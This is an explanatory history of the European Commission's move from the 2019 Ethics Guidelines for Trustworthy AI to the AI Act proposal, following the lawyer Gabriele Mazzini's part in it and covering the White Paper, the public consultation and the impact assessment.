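# Gabriele Mazzini and the European Commission's path from AI ethics guidelines to the AI Act proposal, 2017 to 2021

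## Mazzini's start at the Commission and the 2019 Ethics Guidelines

Gabriele Mazzini is an Italian lawyer who led the drafting of the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission, the EU's executive body, published the proposal on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted an amended version in 2024. Preparation began in April 2018 with a strategy that promised ethics guidelines and ended three years later with a draft law containing bans, compulsory checks and fines. Mazzini worked at the Commission throughout this period. Most of the evidence about his part comes from interviews he gave when the law was finished or nearly so, so it helps to compare his account with documents from the time.

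### How an EU law begins

With few exceptions, only the Commission may propose EU legislation. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, can ask for a proposal but cannot introduce one. They start from the Commission's text but can rewrite it, and they rewrote a good deal of the AI Act proposal.

Before drafting a law, the Commission usually takes preparatory steps. A white paper sets out options and invites comment, but it has no legal force, and many laws are drafted without one. A public consultation gathers the views of companies, authorities, campaign groups and citizens, mostly through an online questionnaire. In an impact assessment, officials compare the possible policies, including doing nothing, and estimate what each would cost and achieve. Mazzini described this process in Brave's *The EU's AI Act*, a podcast recorded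 after the deal on the Act was reached but before the final votes. He said companies and civil society submitted papers during the impact assessment and the consultation, and continued to do so long after the proposal was published.

The Commission's first step on AI was a set of ethics guidelines, which bind nobody, but it eventually chose a regulation. As *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out, an EU regulation binds private companies directly and needs no national law to carry it out.

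### From the EU courts to New York and back

Before joining the Commission, Mazzini worked at the Court of Justice from 2001 to 2003 and in the Parliament's Legal Service from 2004 to 2009, according to the biography in European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*. He had a law degree from the Catholic University in Milan and a doctorate in criminal law from Pavia. In 2009 he left for a master's degree at Harvard and stayed in the United States for eight years.

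Mazzini spent five of those years at the Millennium Villages Project, a development programme in sub-Saharan Africa that the economist Jeffrey Sachs founded and directed. He was its Associate General Counsel, according to EY's *Gabriele Mazzini*, an interview given after he left the Commission. In *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview with Samila from the summer of 2024, he said that he became interested in technology and policy while working on the project. He also advised young companies in New York that worked on emergency communications and energy. By then, his legal practice had covered criminal law, fisheries, agriculture, contracts, corporate governance and intellectual property. He calls this experience "eclectic" and thinks it prepared him to work on AI, which affects most branches of law.

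Mazzini came back to Brussels in August 2017 wanting to make technology policy. AI was not yet a buzzword there, he recalls. People were talking about data, robots and the "internet of things" (everyday devices with sensors and a network connection). He first worked on liability, which determines who pays when such a device or a robot causes harm.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, producers had to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the producers had not been careless. But the injured person had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is harder when a machine's hardware, software and data come from different firms. In February 2017 the European Parliament had passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, asking the Commission to propose liability rules and to consider a legal status for the most autonomous robots.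 *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) counts the resolution among the EU's prominent early moves on AI.

In Aurora Live's November 2024 interview *Gabriele Mazzini*, Mazzini said that his department at the time, which he did not name, did not ultimately lead the work on the Act. DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, later took the lead, and Mazzini became its team leader for the AI Act.

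### The 2018 paper

Alongside his work on liability, Mazzini spent his weekends over several months studying how AI affected privacy, fundamental rights, product safety and consumer protection, and writing papers about it, he told Brave. In 2018, well before the Commission began work on the Act, he drafted what he described to Aurora Live as a "quite comprehensive paper" on AI and EU law.

This is very probably "A system of governance for Artificial Intelligence", his chapter on the points where AI and EU law meet, published in *Digital Revolution* (De Franceschi and Schulze, 2019). The book collects papers from a conference of European lawyers at Mogliano Veneto, near Venice, on 19 and 20 April 2018, a few days before the Commission published its approach to AI. Mazzini's chapter is the only one in the part headed "The Approach of the European Commission on Artificial Intelligence".

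The chapter covers EU law field by field in just over fifty pages. It starts with product safety and a possible tension between AI and the existing rules, then discusses how safety relates to risk. The product liability section covers the meaning of "defect", the burden of proof and the "later defect" defence. Under the 1985 directive, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. That defence is difficult to apply to software that changes after sale through updates or further learning.

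The next part covers consumer protection. EU law judges many commercial practices by their effect on an "average consumer", a reasonably well-informed and attentive person, and it is unclear how useful that standard is once a seller can tailor each offer to the individual. The longest part, about twenty pages, covers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It discusses when the inferences that an AI system draws about people fall under the GDPR, what counts as a decision "based solely on automated processing", and whether people have a right to an explanation. There is no separate part on fundamental rights, which Mazzini also lists among his weekend subjects.

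In the podcast, Mazzini said he had concluded from this period that AI touches nearly all sectoral legislation because it is a general-purpose technology, and that a response confined to a single sector would miss most of it. The Act later followed the same thinking as a horizontal law, one that covers all sectors.

He also told Brave that he thinks the studying ultimately led to his being asked to work on the Act. He told EY more loosely that political demand for a law emerged and he was ready. The two accounts are compatible, and a Commission looking for a drafter would plausibly turn to an official who had already studied the subject. But both accounts rest on his word alone, and his "I think" in the podcast suggests that he was inferring other people's reasons.

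### The April 2018 strategy and the expert group

The Commission's president has an independent advisory body on ethical questions, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which called in March 2018 for a common ethical and legal framework for AI. The next month, 25 European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. The Commission then published its first AI strategy, the communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April.

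The *Preface* to a debate on AI policy summarises the strategy's three pillars. The first was at least €20 billion in public and private investment by the end of 2020, the second was preparation for changes in the labour market, and the third was an "appropriate ethical and legal framework". Under the third, the Commission promised ethics guidelines for AI and guidance on interpreting the Product Liability Directive. It also announced a report on safety and liability because, as it later wrote in that report, AI, connected devices and robotics were changing the characteristics of many products and services.

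The plan included legal work from the beginning, but mainly to keep existing law up to date. The strategy did not commit the Commission to an AI statute. Mazzini's biography for the European Angel Summit dates his contribution to the Commission's AI policy from this strategy, and OECD's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a biography from 2024, credits him with work on liability for emerging technologies. He therefore seems to have worked on the liability side of the plan. The Commission gave the ethics side to outsiders.

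In June 2018, after an open call, the Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to the High-Level Expert Group on AI. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. The group's mandate was to write the ethics guidelines, then recommend policies and investments, and to steer the AI Alliance, an online forum where anyone could register and comment on the group's work. It had no power to make rules. The group published a first draft of the guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. The final version came out on 8 April 2019, and the policy and investment recommendations in June 2019.

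Mazzini was not one of the group's 52 members, and there is no record of him having a role in it. Nathalie Smuha, another Commission official at the time, coordinated its work. Mazzini has spoken of the group as an observer, telling Aurora Live that it and the AI Alliance began a structured exchange between the Commission and the outside world.

### What the Ethics Guidelines contain

The group's goal was "trustworthy AI", which it defined as AI that complies with all applicable law, meets ethical standards beyond legal compliance, and is robust. The group included both technical and social robustness because a system built with good intentions can still do harm.

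The group derived four principles from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and Charter: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, how it reached a decision that affects them. The members acknowledged that these principles can conflict. Predictive policing, for example, may prevent harm by reducing crime, but it requires surveillance that limits liberty and privacy. The group asked for reasoned, documented choices in such cases rather than offering a formula.

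Principles at this height do not tell an engineer much, so the group turned them into seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight. People should be able to make informed decisions about a system and to challenge it, and a human should be able to step in or to decide not to use it at all.
2. Technical robustness and safety. The system should withstand attacks, have a fallback plan for when things go wrong, and give accurate and reproducible results.
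3. Privacy and data governance. This covers the protection of personal data, the quality of the data that developers use, and control over who has access to it.
4. Transparency. Developers should keep records that let others trace a decision, explain it in terms the affected person can follow, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Developers should look for unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and consult those whom the system may affect.
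6. Societal and environmental well-being. The group asked developers to consider energy use as well as effects on social relationships and democracy.
7. Accountability. Auditors should be able to examine a system, and people whom it harms should have a way to obtain redress.

The last chapter breaks these down into an assessment list, a long set of questions for organisations that develop or use AI. The questions include whether they have assessed the effects on fundamental rights and whether there is a "stop button" or other safe way to abort an operation. The group presented the list as a pilot version that organisations could try and report back on from June to December 2019, and more than 350 took part. A revised list came out in July 2020.

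The group deliberately left out what a legislator would most need to know. Its members named lawfulness as a component of trustworthy AI, but the guidelines cover only the ethical and robust components and assume that everyone obeys existing law. They do not specify which of the seven requirements the law should make compulsory, for which systems, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored them. They also do not sort AI systems into classes. The group observed that a music recommender raises fewer ethical concerns than a system that proposes critical medical treatment, and it wanted users to adapt the guidelines to the case, but all seven requirements apply to both systems. The members deferred matters that might need new legislation to their June recommendations.

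Larsson (2020), in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, compared the guidelines with existing legislation that overlapped with them, especially data protection law, and concluded that the governance of AI had to move from principles to processes. The assessment list was a step in that direction, but it was voluntary and organisations assessed themselves.

Mazzini told Aurora Live that the guidelines were "not a deliverable of the European Commission" but of a separate group. He is right about the authorship. According to a notice in the document, Commission staff helped to prepare it, but the views in it are the group's and not an official position of the Commission. Still, the group was not entirely separate from the Commission, which had chosen its members and set its task. On the day the guidelines appeared, the Commission also issued its own communication,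 *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, in which it welcomed them, backed the seven requirements and noted that the guidelines created no new legal obligations.

### The "ethics washing" dispute

That same day Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the 52, attacked the guidelines in an article titled "Ethics washing made in Europe" in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. By ethics washing he meant staging ethical debates to buy time, reassure the public and delay or prevent regulation. He called the guidelines lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague. He also called "trustworthy AI" a marketing story that industry had invented, arguing that only people can be trustworthy.

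As evidence, Metzinger wrote that the group had, by his count, only four ethicists, while industry was heavily represented. He also described what happened to a list of "red lines" he had worked on with a colleague, which covered uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He wrote that the chair asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed, and that industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive vision then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well.

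The published text matches Metzinger's account of the wording. It lists citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as examples of "critical concerns" and does not call for a general ban on either. The only source for the motives behind this wording is his own account of closed-door meetings, and he says some of the resistance came from members who did not represent companies. He was not proud of the compromise, but he still considered it the best text of its kind in the world.

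Other members disagreed about what such a text could achieve. Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher at Oxford, worried about "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever of the dozens of available codes suits what it already does. He argued later in 2019 that only a shared public standard could stop this, and the guidelines were the closest thing the EU had to one. His argument addresses a somewhat different complaint from Metzinger's, because a common standard without enforcement can still serve as a substitute for law. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar also in the group, took a position closer to Metzinger's. With Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna, she proposed "an end to ethics washing" through human rights standards, backed by independent oversight with legal powers.

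The question had come up inside the Commission before the group finished its work. Paul Nemitz, a senior official in the Commission's justice department, asked in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018) which AI problems a democracy can safely leave to ethics and which need enforceable rules. He strongly favoured law.

Metzinger feared that non-binding norms would replace binding ones. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the opposite, with "fuzzy ethics" seeping into binding law. The April 2021 proposal only partly reflected Metzinger's red lines. It would have banned social scoring by public authorities, but it excluded military AI from its scope.

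## The decision to legislate and the White Paper of February 2020

### The June 2019 recommendations

The expert group had left the question of new legislation to its second report, a set of 33 policy and investment recommendations released on 26 June 2019. Smuha (2019) explained in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group's first report, the ethics guidelines, was for people who develop or use AI. The recommendations advised EU institutions and member states on policy, including "an adequate regulatory framework, beyond ethical guidance".

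The experts were cautious about new law but did not rule it out. Drozdiak (2020), in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, reported that they wanted to avoid "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation", yet asked governments to restrict lethal autonomous weapons and to consider new rules on unjustified tracking through facial recognition. They also favoured risk-based governance and a full mapping of the relevant EU laws, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU high level working group on AI* reports their suggestion that the EU consider a mandatory trustworthiness assessment for systems with a significant impact. This would have made something like the guidelines' voluntary assessment list compulsory for some systems.

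Fanny Hidvegi, the European policy manager of the digital rights organisation Access Now, was a member of the group, but Access Now still criticised the group's recommendations. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, it argued that they did too little to enforce human rights, and it called for concrete policies.

### A promise of legislation within 100 days

Three weeks later, Ursula von der Leyen, the candidate for president of the Commission, made a political commitment to legislate. In her programme of 16 July, *A Union that strives for more* (2019), she promised to "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to the "human and ethical implications" of AI in her first 100 days in office. The European Parliament elected her the same day.

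She took office on 1 December 2019, so the 100 days ran until 9 March 2020, very little time for a bill that first needs a consultation and an impact assessment. Soon after her election, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, doubted that the Commission could meet the deadline, even with the expert group's work to build on. After Parliament questioned the future commissioners that autumn, Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen Commission's major projects* reported rumours that the initiative would be "relatively hollow", an action plan based on the expert group's ethical principles.

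The Commission published a white paper on 19 February 2020, Ursula von der Leyen's 81st day in office. A legal briefing on Mondaq noted that this fell short of the binding legislation she had announced. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also restated her promise in milder terms, as "a coordinated European approach" on AI, without the word "legislation".

As with AI, she missed her own deadline on pay transparency, for which she had promised binding rules within 100 days. The European Commission's *Annex I* to its work programme for 2020, a list of planned initiatives, scheduled both those rules and a legislative follow-up to the White Paper for the last quarter of the year.

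### The leaked draft

In mid-January 2020 the press obtained a draft of the White Paper written in December. A possible ban on facial recognition in public places made the headlines, but the draft was mainly a list of ways to regulate AI. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy in Freiburg, described three main options:

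1. A voluntary label for "ethical/trustworthy AI", which developers could use if they met certain conditions.
2. Requirements for public authorities only, similar to a Canadian directive on automated decisions. Authorities would have to assess the impact of their algorithms, test data for bias, offer redress and publish reports.
3. Binding requirements for high-risk applications in both the public and the private sector.

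The Commission could combine any of these options with changes to safety and liability law and with supervision by national authorities. Gasparotti and Harta thought the Commission seemed to prefer the third.

The drafters raised the facial recognition ban under the second option. It would have lasted three to five years and applied to companies as well as authorities, with possible exceptions for research and security, while officials developed a method for assessing the technology's effects. But the drafters immediately argued against it, calling a ban "a far-reaching measure that might hamper the development and uptake of this technology", as quoted by Drozdiak. They preferred to apply the GDPR in full, as Statewatch pointed out in *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*.

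A new draft dated 21 January contained neither the ban nor the special duties for public authorities, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) wrote that the Commission dropped the ban after the leak, when stakeholders objected to it. The objections may have contributed, but they can hardly be the whole explanation, because the new draft came only a few days after the leak and the drafters had already advised against a ban in December.

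In the final White Paper, the Commission classed "remote biometric identification" as high-risk in every case. The term means identifying many people at a distance in a public space by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The Commission noted that EU data protection law already prohibited this in principle, with limited exceptions. It promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify the practice, wording that left room for a later ban.

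### Why the guidelines were not enough

The White Paper has two main parts. The shorter one covers investment, research and skills, which the Commission called an "ecosystem of excellence". The regulatory part, the "ecosystem of trust", fills well over half of the document and starts from the idea that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it.

Feedback from organisations that tried out the assessment list in the Ethics Guidelines showed the Commission that existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements. In many sectors, however, no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. Member states were also starting to act separately. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules for harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, and Malta had introduced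 voluntary certification. The Commission feared that companies would face different rules in each country.

It then listed five weaknesses in existing law:

- **Enforcement.** When nobody can see how a system reached a decision, it is hard to prove that the decision broke the law, for example by discriminating.
- **Scope.** General product safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own.
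- **Change after sale.** Safety law mostly dealt with risks present when a product went on the market, but updates and machine learning can create new ones.
- **Responsibility.** The law usually held the producer responsible for safety. The rules became unclear if another company added AI to the product later.
- **The meaning of safety.** Existing rules did not explicitly address some of the risks from cyberattacks or lost connections. One example was a children's smartwatch that does not injure the wearer but lets a stranger reach the child.

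Some of these problems required only amendments to existing laws. The Commission concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed" as well.

### The two-part test for high risk

The Commission wanted the new rules to apply only where the risk justified them. Under the White Paper, an application would normally count as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely and its particular use within that sector was also risky.

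The law would list all the sectors, and the Commission would review the list periodically. The White Paper gave as examples healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, which might include border control, the courts and social security. Under the second condition, a use might be high-risk if it had legal or similarly significant effects on someone's rights, if it could cause death, injury or serious damage, or if people could not reasonably avoid its effects.

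Two kinds of hospital software show why the Commission wanted both conditions. Software that schedules appointments meets the first because healthcare is a listed sector, but it fails the second because a fault will normally cause delay and annoyance rather than serious harm. The Commission itself used it as an example of a system that needs no new rules. Software that looks for tumours in scans meets both conditions and would be high-risk, because missing a tumour can be fatal.

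Two types of use were exceptions and would count as high-risk in any sector. One was AI in recruitment and in other situations that affect workers' rights. The other was remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. A supermarket's software for sorting job applications would therefore be high-risk even if retail was not on the list.

Under the two-part test, a harmful use could fall outside the rules because its sector was not listed. Finance, for instance, was not among the named examples, yet the Commission used a system that rejects credit card applications to illustrate how human oversight of high-risk systems might work. The list was provisional, so this is not strictly a contradiction, but it shows how much would depend on the choice of sectors. The Commission replaced the test before it published the 2021 proposal.

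### From seven ethics requirements to binding ones

The Commission set out six types of requirement for high-risk applications. Developers would have to train their systems on data broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to prevent unlawful discrimination. They would have to keep records of the data and how they had built and tested the system. Users would have to receive clear information about what the system could do, where it was unreliable and how accurate it was likely to be. The system would have to give reproducible results, cope with errors and withstand attacks.

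Human oversight, the fifth type, could take several forms. A person might have to approve each decision before it took effect, as with a refusal of social security benefits, or be available to review it afterwards. In a driverless car, oversight might mean a stop button, or a design that makes the car stop when visibility is poor. The sixth type was special rules for uses such as remote biometric identification.

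The Commission said that it had taken the Ethics Guidelines into account, and most of the list does come from them. But it kept some requirements only in part:

| Ethics Guidelines (2019) | Candidate for binding law (2020) | Missing from the binding list |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Helping people make informed decisions about a system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Very little |
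| Privacy and data governance | Training data, records | New privacy rules, since the GDPR already applied |
| Transparency | Records, information for users, notice that one is dealing with AI | Explaining a decision to the person it affects |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data | Accessibility, consulting the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | The whole requirement |
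| Accountability | No separate requirement | Audit and redress, which the Commission treated under enforcement |

The requirements that carried over best are those an inspector can check in a product or its paperwork. It is much harder to test whether a system is good for democracy. But the Commission did not give this reason, and it does not explain every omission, since energy use is easy enough to measure. Elsewhere in the White Paper, the Commission suggested that societal and environmental well-being could become a principle of its coordinated plan with member states, which concerns investment and cooperation and does not bind companies.

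The special rules on biometric identification have no direct counterpart among the seven requirements. They are closer to the guidelines' "critical concerns", which included the tracking of individuals. Metzinger had also wanted red lines on military AI and citizen scoring. The White Paper excludes military AI from its scope, does not mention citizen scoring, and proposes no outright bans.

### Checks before sale and a voluntary label

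Under the Ethics Guidelines, organisations assessed themselves. For high-risk applications the Commission now wanted an "objective, prior conformity assessment", meaning a check against the legal requirements before a system went on the market. This could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could include checks of the algorithm and the training data. Companies based outside the EU would also have to pass. If a system failed because of poor training data, its developer might have to retrain it in the EU.

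This extended the EU's product rules, and the Commission wanted to use existing checks wherever it could. The tumour-detection software, for example, would already count as a medical device, so its medical device assessment would also cover the AI requirements. A system that kept learning might need several assessments over its lifetime. National authorities would also monitor systems after sale, partly because their effects on fundamental rights depend on how people use them.

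Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. Developers control how a system is built but often have little control over its use, so some duties would fall on the "deployer", the person or organisation using it.

Other applications would face no new binding requirements. Their developers could apply for a voluntary quality label by agreeing to meet the high-risk requirements or a similar set designed for the label. A company that used the label would have to meet its conditions. The label had been an alternative to binding rules in the December draft, but by February it had become an addition to them for systems they did not cover.

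### Mazzini's part in the White Paper

Mazzini's biography for the European Angel Summit states that he "co-authored" the White Paper. His OECD biography says only that he "shaped" it. Neither identifies the parts he wrote, and the White Paper names no individual authors. Speakers often supply such biographies themselves, so these two may not be independent evidence.

The claim is still plausible, because the White Paper's legal analysis covers several problems Mazzini had studied in his 2018 chapter, including software that changes after sale and the difficulty of proving a defect. But other officials were working on the same problems, so the overlap does not show which passages are his.

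Mazzini has described the White Paper's purpose in similar terms in two interviews. In November 2024 he told Aurora Live that the Commission had used it to identify "potential ideas" for the eventual legal framework and to attract feedback on them. In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview for the venture capital firm Brighteye after Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024, he said the aim was to stimulate debate and gather feedback.

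### How open the choice still was

In the same interview with Spence, however, Mazzini spoke of when "the Commission decided to move forward with AI regulation in 2019". If the Commission had already decided to regulate, it is unclear what was left for the public to debate in 2020.

The documents partly support his date. Von der Leyen promised legislation in July 2019, and by December officials were drafting a paper that leaned towards binding rules for high-risk systems. But she made that promise as a candidate, and her team of commissioners took office only on 1 December. The clearest early commitment by the Commission as a whole is its 2020 work programme. According to a later planning table from the European Commission (2020), it adopted the programme on 29 January 2020, three weeks before the White Paper. The programme's *Annex I* describes the follow-up as "legislative" and names a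 legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the single market.

According to a footnote in the annex, such plans were "indicative only" and could change, notably after an impact assessment. The word "legislative" also left open what kind of law the Commission would propose. The Commission noted in the White Paper that even a voluntary label would need a new legal instrument. It could have kept its promise to legislate by creating a label, or by amending product safety and liability laws, without imposing general requirements on high-risk AI. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission still formally compared a voluntary label and a sector-by-sector approach with a horizontal law.

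Mazzini's two statements are therefore compatible if the 2019 decision was to legislate in some form. The Commission may not have thought every form equally likely, though, since it developed only one in detail in the White Paper, including the records that developers would keep and the bodies that might inspect them. People who answered the consultation could still hope to change which systems the law covered and how strict it was, but probably had little chance of persuading the Commission not to propose a law.

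## The public consultation and the impact assessment, 2020 to 2021

### Who answered the consultation

The Commission opened its consultation on 19 February 2020, the day it published the White Paper, and closed it on 14 June. Anyone could fill in an online questionnaire on three subjects: support for the use of AI, options for regulating it, and safety and liability. Respondents could also send position papers, and the Commission received 408.

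The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) gives two totals for the consultation replies, more than 1,215 in one passage and more than 1,250 in another. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from an electronics industry association, gives the higher figure and includes standalone position papers in it. The lower figure probably counts only questionnaires.

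EU citizens made up 35% of the respondents, universities and research institutions 14%, and small and medium-sized companies 7%. One question was whether existing law could deal with the concerns about AI. Among the small and medium-sized companies, 40% wanted new legislation, 37% saw gaps in existing law and 16% thought it sufficient. Among research institutions, 48% wanted new legislation, 35% saw gaps and 2% thought existing law sufficient. Most large companies also considered the law insufficient, and almost no civil society organisation was content with it.

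These percentages do not measure European opinion, because the respondents selected themselves, and people who answer a questionnaire about AI regulation usually have a stake in it or a strong view. The numbers are also small. If 7% of the respondents were small and medium-sized companies, that is about 85 firms, and the 16% of them who were happy with existing law are about 14 firms. The replies can show which objections existed and where the groups differed. Most businesses did not defend the existing law, which is informative because they had the clearest motive to do so.

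The Commission also cited a survey of 500 German companies by TÜV, an association whose members earn their income from inspections. In the survey, 87% of companies favoured a risk-based approach to regulation, but 54% thought that regulating AI inhibits innovation.

### What the respondents disagreed about

Of the respondents, 42.5% supported the White Paper's central idea of binding rules for high-risk applications only, while 30.6% had doubts. Small and medium-sized companies favoured it by 51% to 21%, but more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it. On facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public spaces, 28% wanted a general ban and 29% wanted EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it. Citizens were much more likely to want a ban (55%) than other groups.

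Mireille Hildebrandt, a professor of law and technology in Brussels, opposed the high-risk limit in *Comments on White Paper on AI (EC)*. She thought the law should cover every automated system with a significant effect on people, whether it learns from data or follows rules that a programmer wrote. In her view the danger comes from automation itself, which multiplies the effects of a decision, lets people control things from far away, and makes harm harder to foresee and put right. She also thought a high-risk test could miss harm that builds up from many small risks, especially for the worst off. She wanted those who profit from a system to be strictly liable, so they would pay for damage even if they had not been careless.

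A Stanford University group led by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, objected less to grading by risk but wanted finer grades. *Input on the European Commission White Paper “On Artificial Intelligence”* (Schaake, Appel and colleagues, 2020), written in the group's own name and not for the university, proposed a spectrum that would treat a threat to life separately from a threat to privacy or free expression. Governments would certify high-risk applications. Like Hildebrandt, the group wanted obligations well beyond the high-risk category, and developers of low-risk applications would still have to publish an audit by an outside body. SHERPA (2020), a research project on the ethics of AI, was also concerned about how the Commission would assess which applications were high-risk.

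Companies were more wary of regulation. At least 11% of large companies found the White Paper's definition of AI too broad, and at least 19 position papers warned against heavy regulatory burdens. On enforcement, 62% of all respondents wanted checks both before and after sale. Businesses also preferred this combination, but their second choice was self-assessment rather than outside inspection.

### Mazzini's impression of the debate

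Mazzini told Brave that engaging with stakeholders was probably the best part of his job. Because the law would cover all sectors, he dealt with companies, public administrations and civil society groups from every field. He thought the Commission had to engage with industry, which develops the systems, but that it was the Commission's responsibility to "draw a line" between competing interests.

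Mazzini had the impression that stakeholders had always understood that regulation would come at some point. They were less concerned with whether to regulate than with "what type of regulation" to adopt. Some were sceptical about extensive rules, and some would have preferred sectoral rules to a horizontal law. He finds the debate over whether to regulate too narrow, because so much depends on what the rules are.

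The consultation broadly supports what he said. But he was speaking more than three years after it closed, when there was already a deal on the Act, and he did not say which years he meant. Companies that expect a law also have good reason to argue about its contents, even if they would prefer no law.

When the European Commission published the consultation results on 17 July 2020, it announced that "a regulatory proposal will be presented" after an impact assessment. Six days later it released an outline of that assessment for comment. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) lists four options, from the status quo to binding criteria for all applications, so doing nothing was formally still possible even though the Commission had already said it would act.

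### The six problems

The Commission named six problems in the finished impact assessment. AI creates new risks to safety, and it can violate fundamental rights. Authorities lack the powers and expertise to check it. Companies are unsure which rules apply to them, the public mistrusts the technology, and member states may respond with conflicting national laws.

The Commission thought that the problems followed from one another, as in the case of recruitment software. If a rejected applicant suspects discrimination, an authority has to find out how the software ranked the candidates to prove it, but no law requires anyone to keep the records. The developer was in the best position to test for bias, yet equality and data protection law mostly binds the employer who uses the software. The employer risks breaking the law with a product it cannot inspect and may decide not to buy it. If such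 cases become known, people lose trust in AI, and national governments come under pressure to legislate on their own.

It was much less clear how often this happened. The Commission pointed to a growing number of legal challenges but admitted that robust and representative evidence of harm was scarce, partly because nobody was systematically monitoring such harm.

### Why ethics codes were not enough

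The Commission compared every option with a baseline in which the EU passed no AI law. Under it, the Commission would still update product safety rules and encourage voluntary standards, perhaps based on the Ethics Guidelines, and companies would report on their own compliance. The baseline roughly matched the EU's position in 2019, so the Commission's arguments against it are also its arguments for moving from ethics to law.

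The impact assessment predicted that more and more companies would adopt ethical principles to reassure customers. But people affected by an AI system cannot enforce these principles, and no regulator has the power to check whether a company follows them. Consumers would also need an extraordinary amount of time to work out which promises applied to which product.

Untrustworthy systems would then reach the market, and the Commission feared a backlash against AI as a whole, including the products of careful companies. Its example was facial recognition. In March 2020 a forecaster predicted that this market would grow by 14.5% a year. In June, after claims that the technology was discriminatory, IBM stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The Commission conceded that consumers might eventually learn to prefer companies with a good record. But that would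 take several incidents and favour large companies with well-known brands over small ones.

The point about enforcement is hard to dispute, because if nobody can enforce a code, people have no recourse when it is broken. The argument about trust is a prediction, which the Commission supported with a consumer survey in nine countries in which 56% had low trust in the authorities' ability to control AI. That may show a demand for stronger control, but it hardly proves that people would trust AI more once the same authorities had a new law to enforce.

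### From a voluntary label to rules for all AI

The Commission compared five possible measures with the baseline. The mildest was an EU law creating a voluntary "Trustworthy AI" label, which would be stricter than an ethics code for developers who joined. They would have to meet five requirements covering data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. They would assess themselves, but national authorities would check them and could suspend the label or impose fines.

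The Commission did not know how many companies would adopt a voluntary label. It expected public pressure for national laws to continue in at least some countries, because unlabelled systems would remain on sale. It also thought people would trust rules they could enforce in court more than voluntary commitments. A label would not tell companies how existing law applied to them.

Under the sectoral approach, the EU would have dealt with risky uses one at a time, for example with separate rules for recruitment software and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound). It would also have revised up to 19 product safety laws, covering areas from toys to railways. Each law could fit its own field, but the laws might define AI differently or contradict each other where several applied to one system. They would also take a long time to pass, and the Commission expected that under this approach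 the EU would act only after concerns had emerged.

The third measure was a horizontal law based on risk. It would have banned a few practices and imposed the label's five requirements on high-risk systems. For other systems, it would have required little more than telling people when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. A variant added voluntary codes of conduct for systems that were not high-risk. The most far-reaching measure would have applied the high-risk rules to all AI.

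The label, the horizontal law and the rules for all AI shared the same five requirements, which the Commission had derived from the Ethics Guidelines, and differed mainly in who had to follow them. The Commission now also explained why it had left out the principle of societal and environmental well-being, which it considered "too vague for a legal act" and too difficult to put into practice.

The Commission dropped the White Paper's list of sectors and decided to identify high-risk systems by their particular uses. Software for managing court documents is harmless even though justice is a sensitive sector, and dangerous uses can occur in sectors that seem safe. For each use, the Commission would consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether people could opt out, and whether anyone could reverse the result. Officials started with 132 uses from a draft international standard.

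### The choice of a horizontal law with codes of conduct

The Commission preferred the horizontal law with voluntary codes. Unlike the voluntary label, it would bind all developers of dangerous systems. It would also give companies one definition of AI and one set of requirements across the EU, which the sectoral approach could not, and it would build trust where people most needed it. In the Commission's view, extending the rules to all AI would make harmless systems more expensive while adding only marginally to trust in them.

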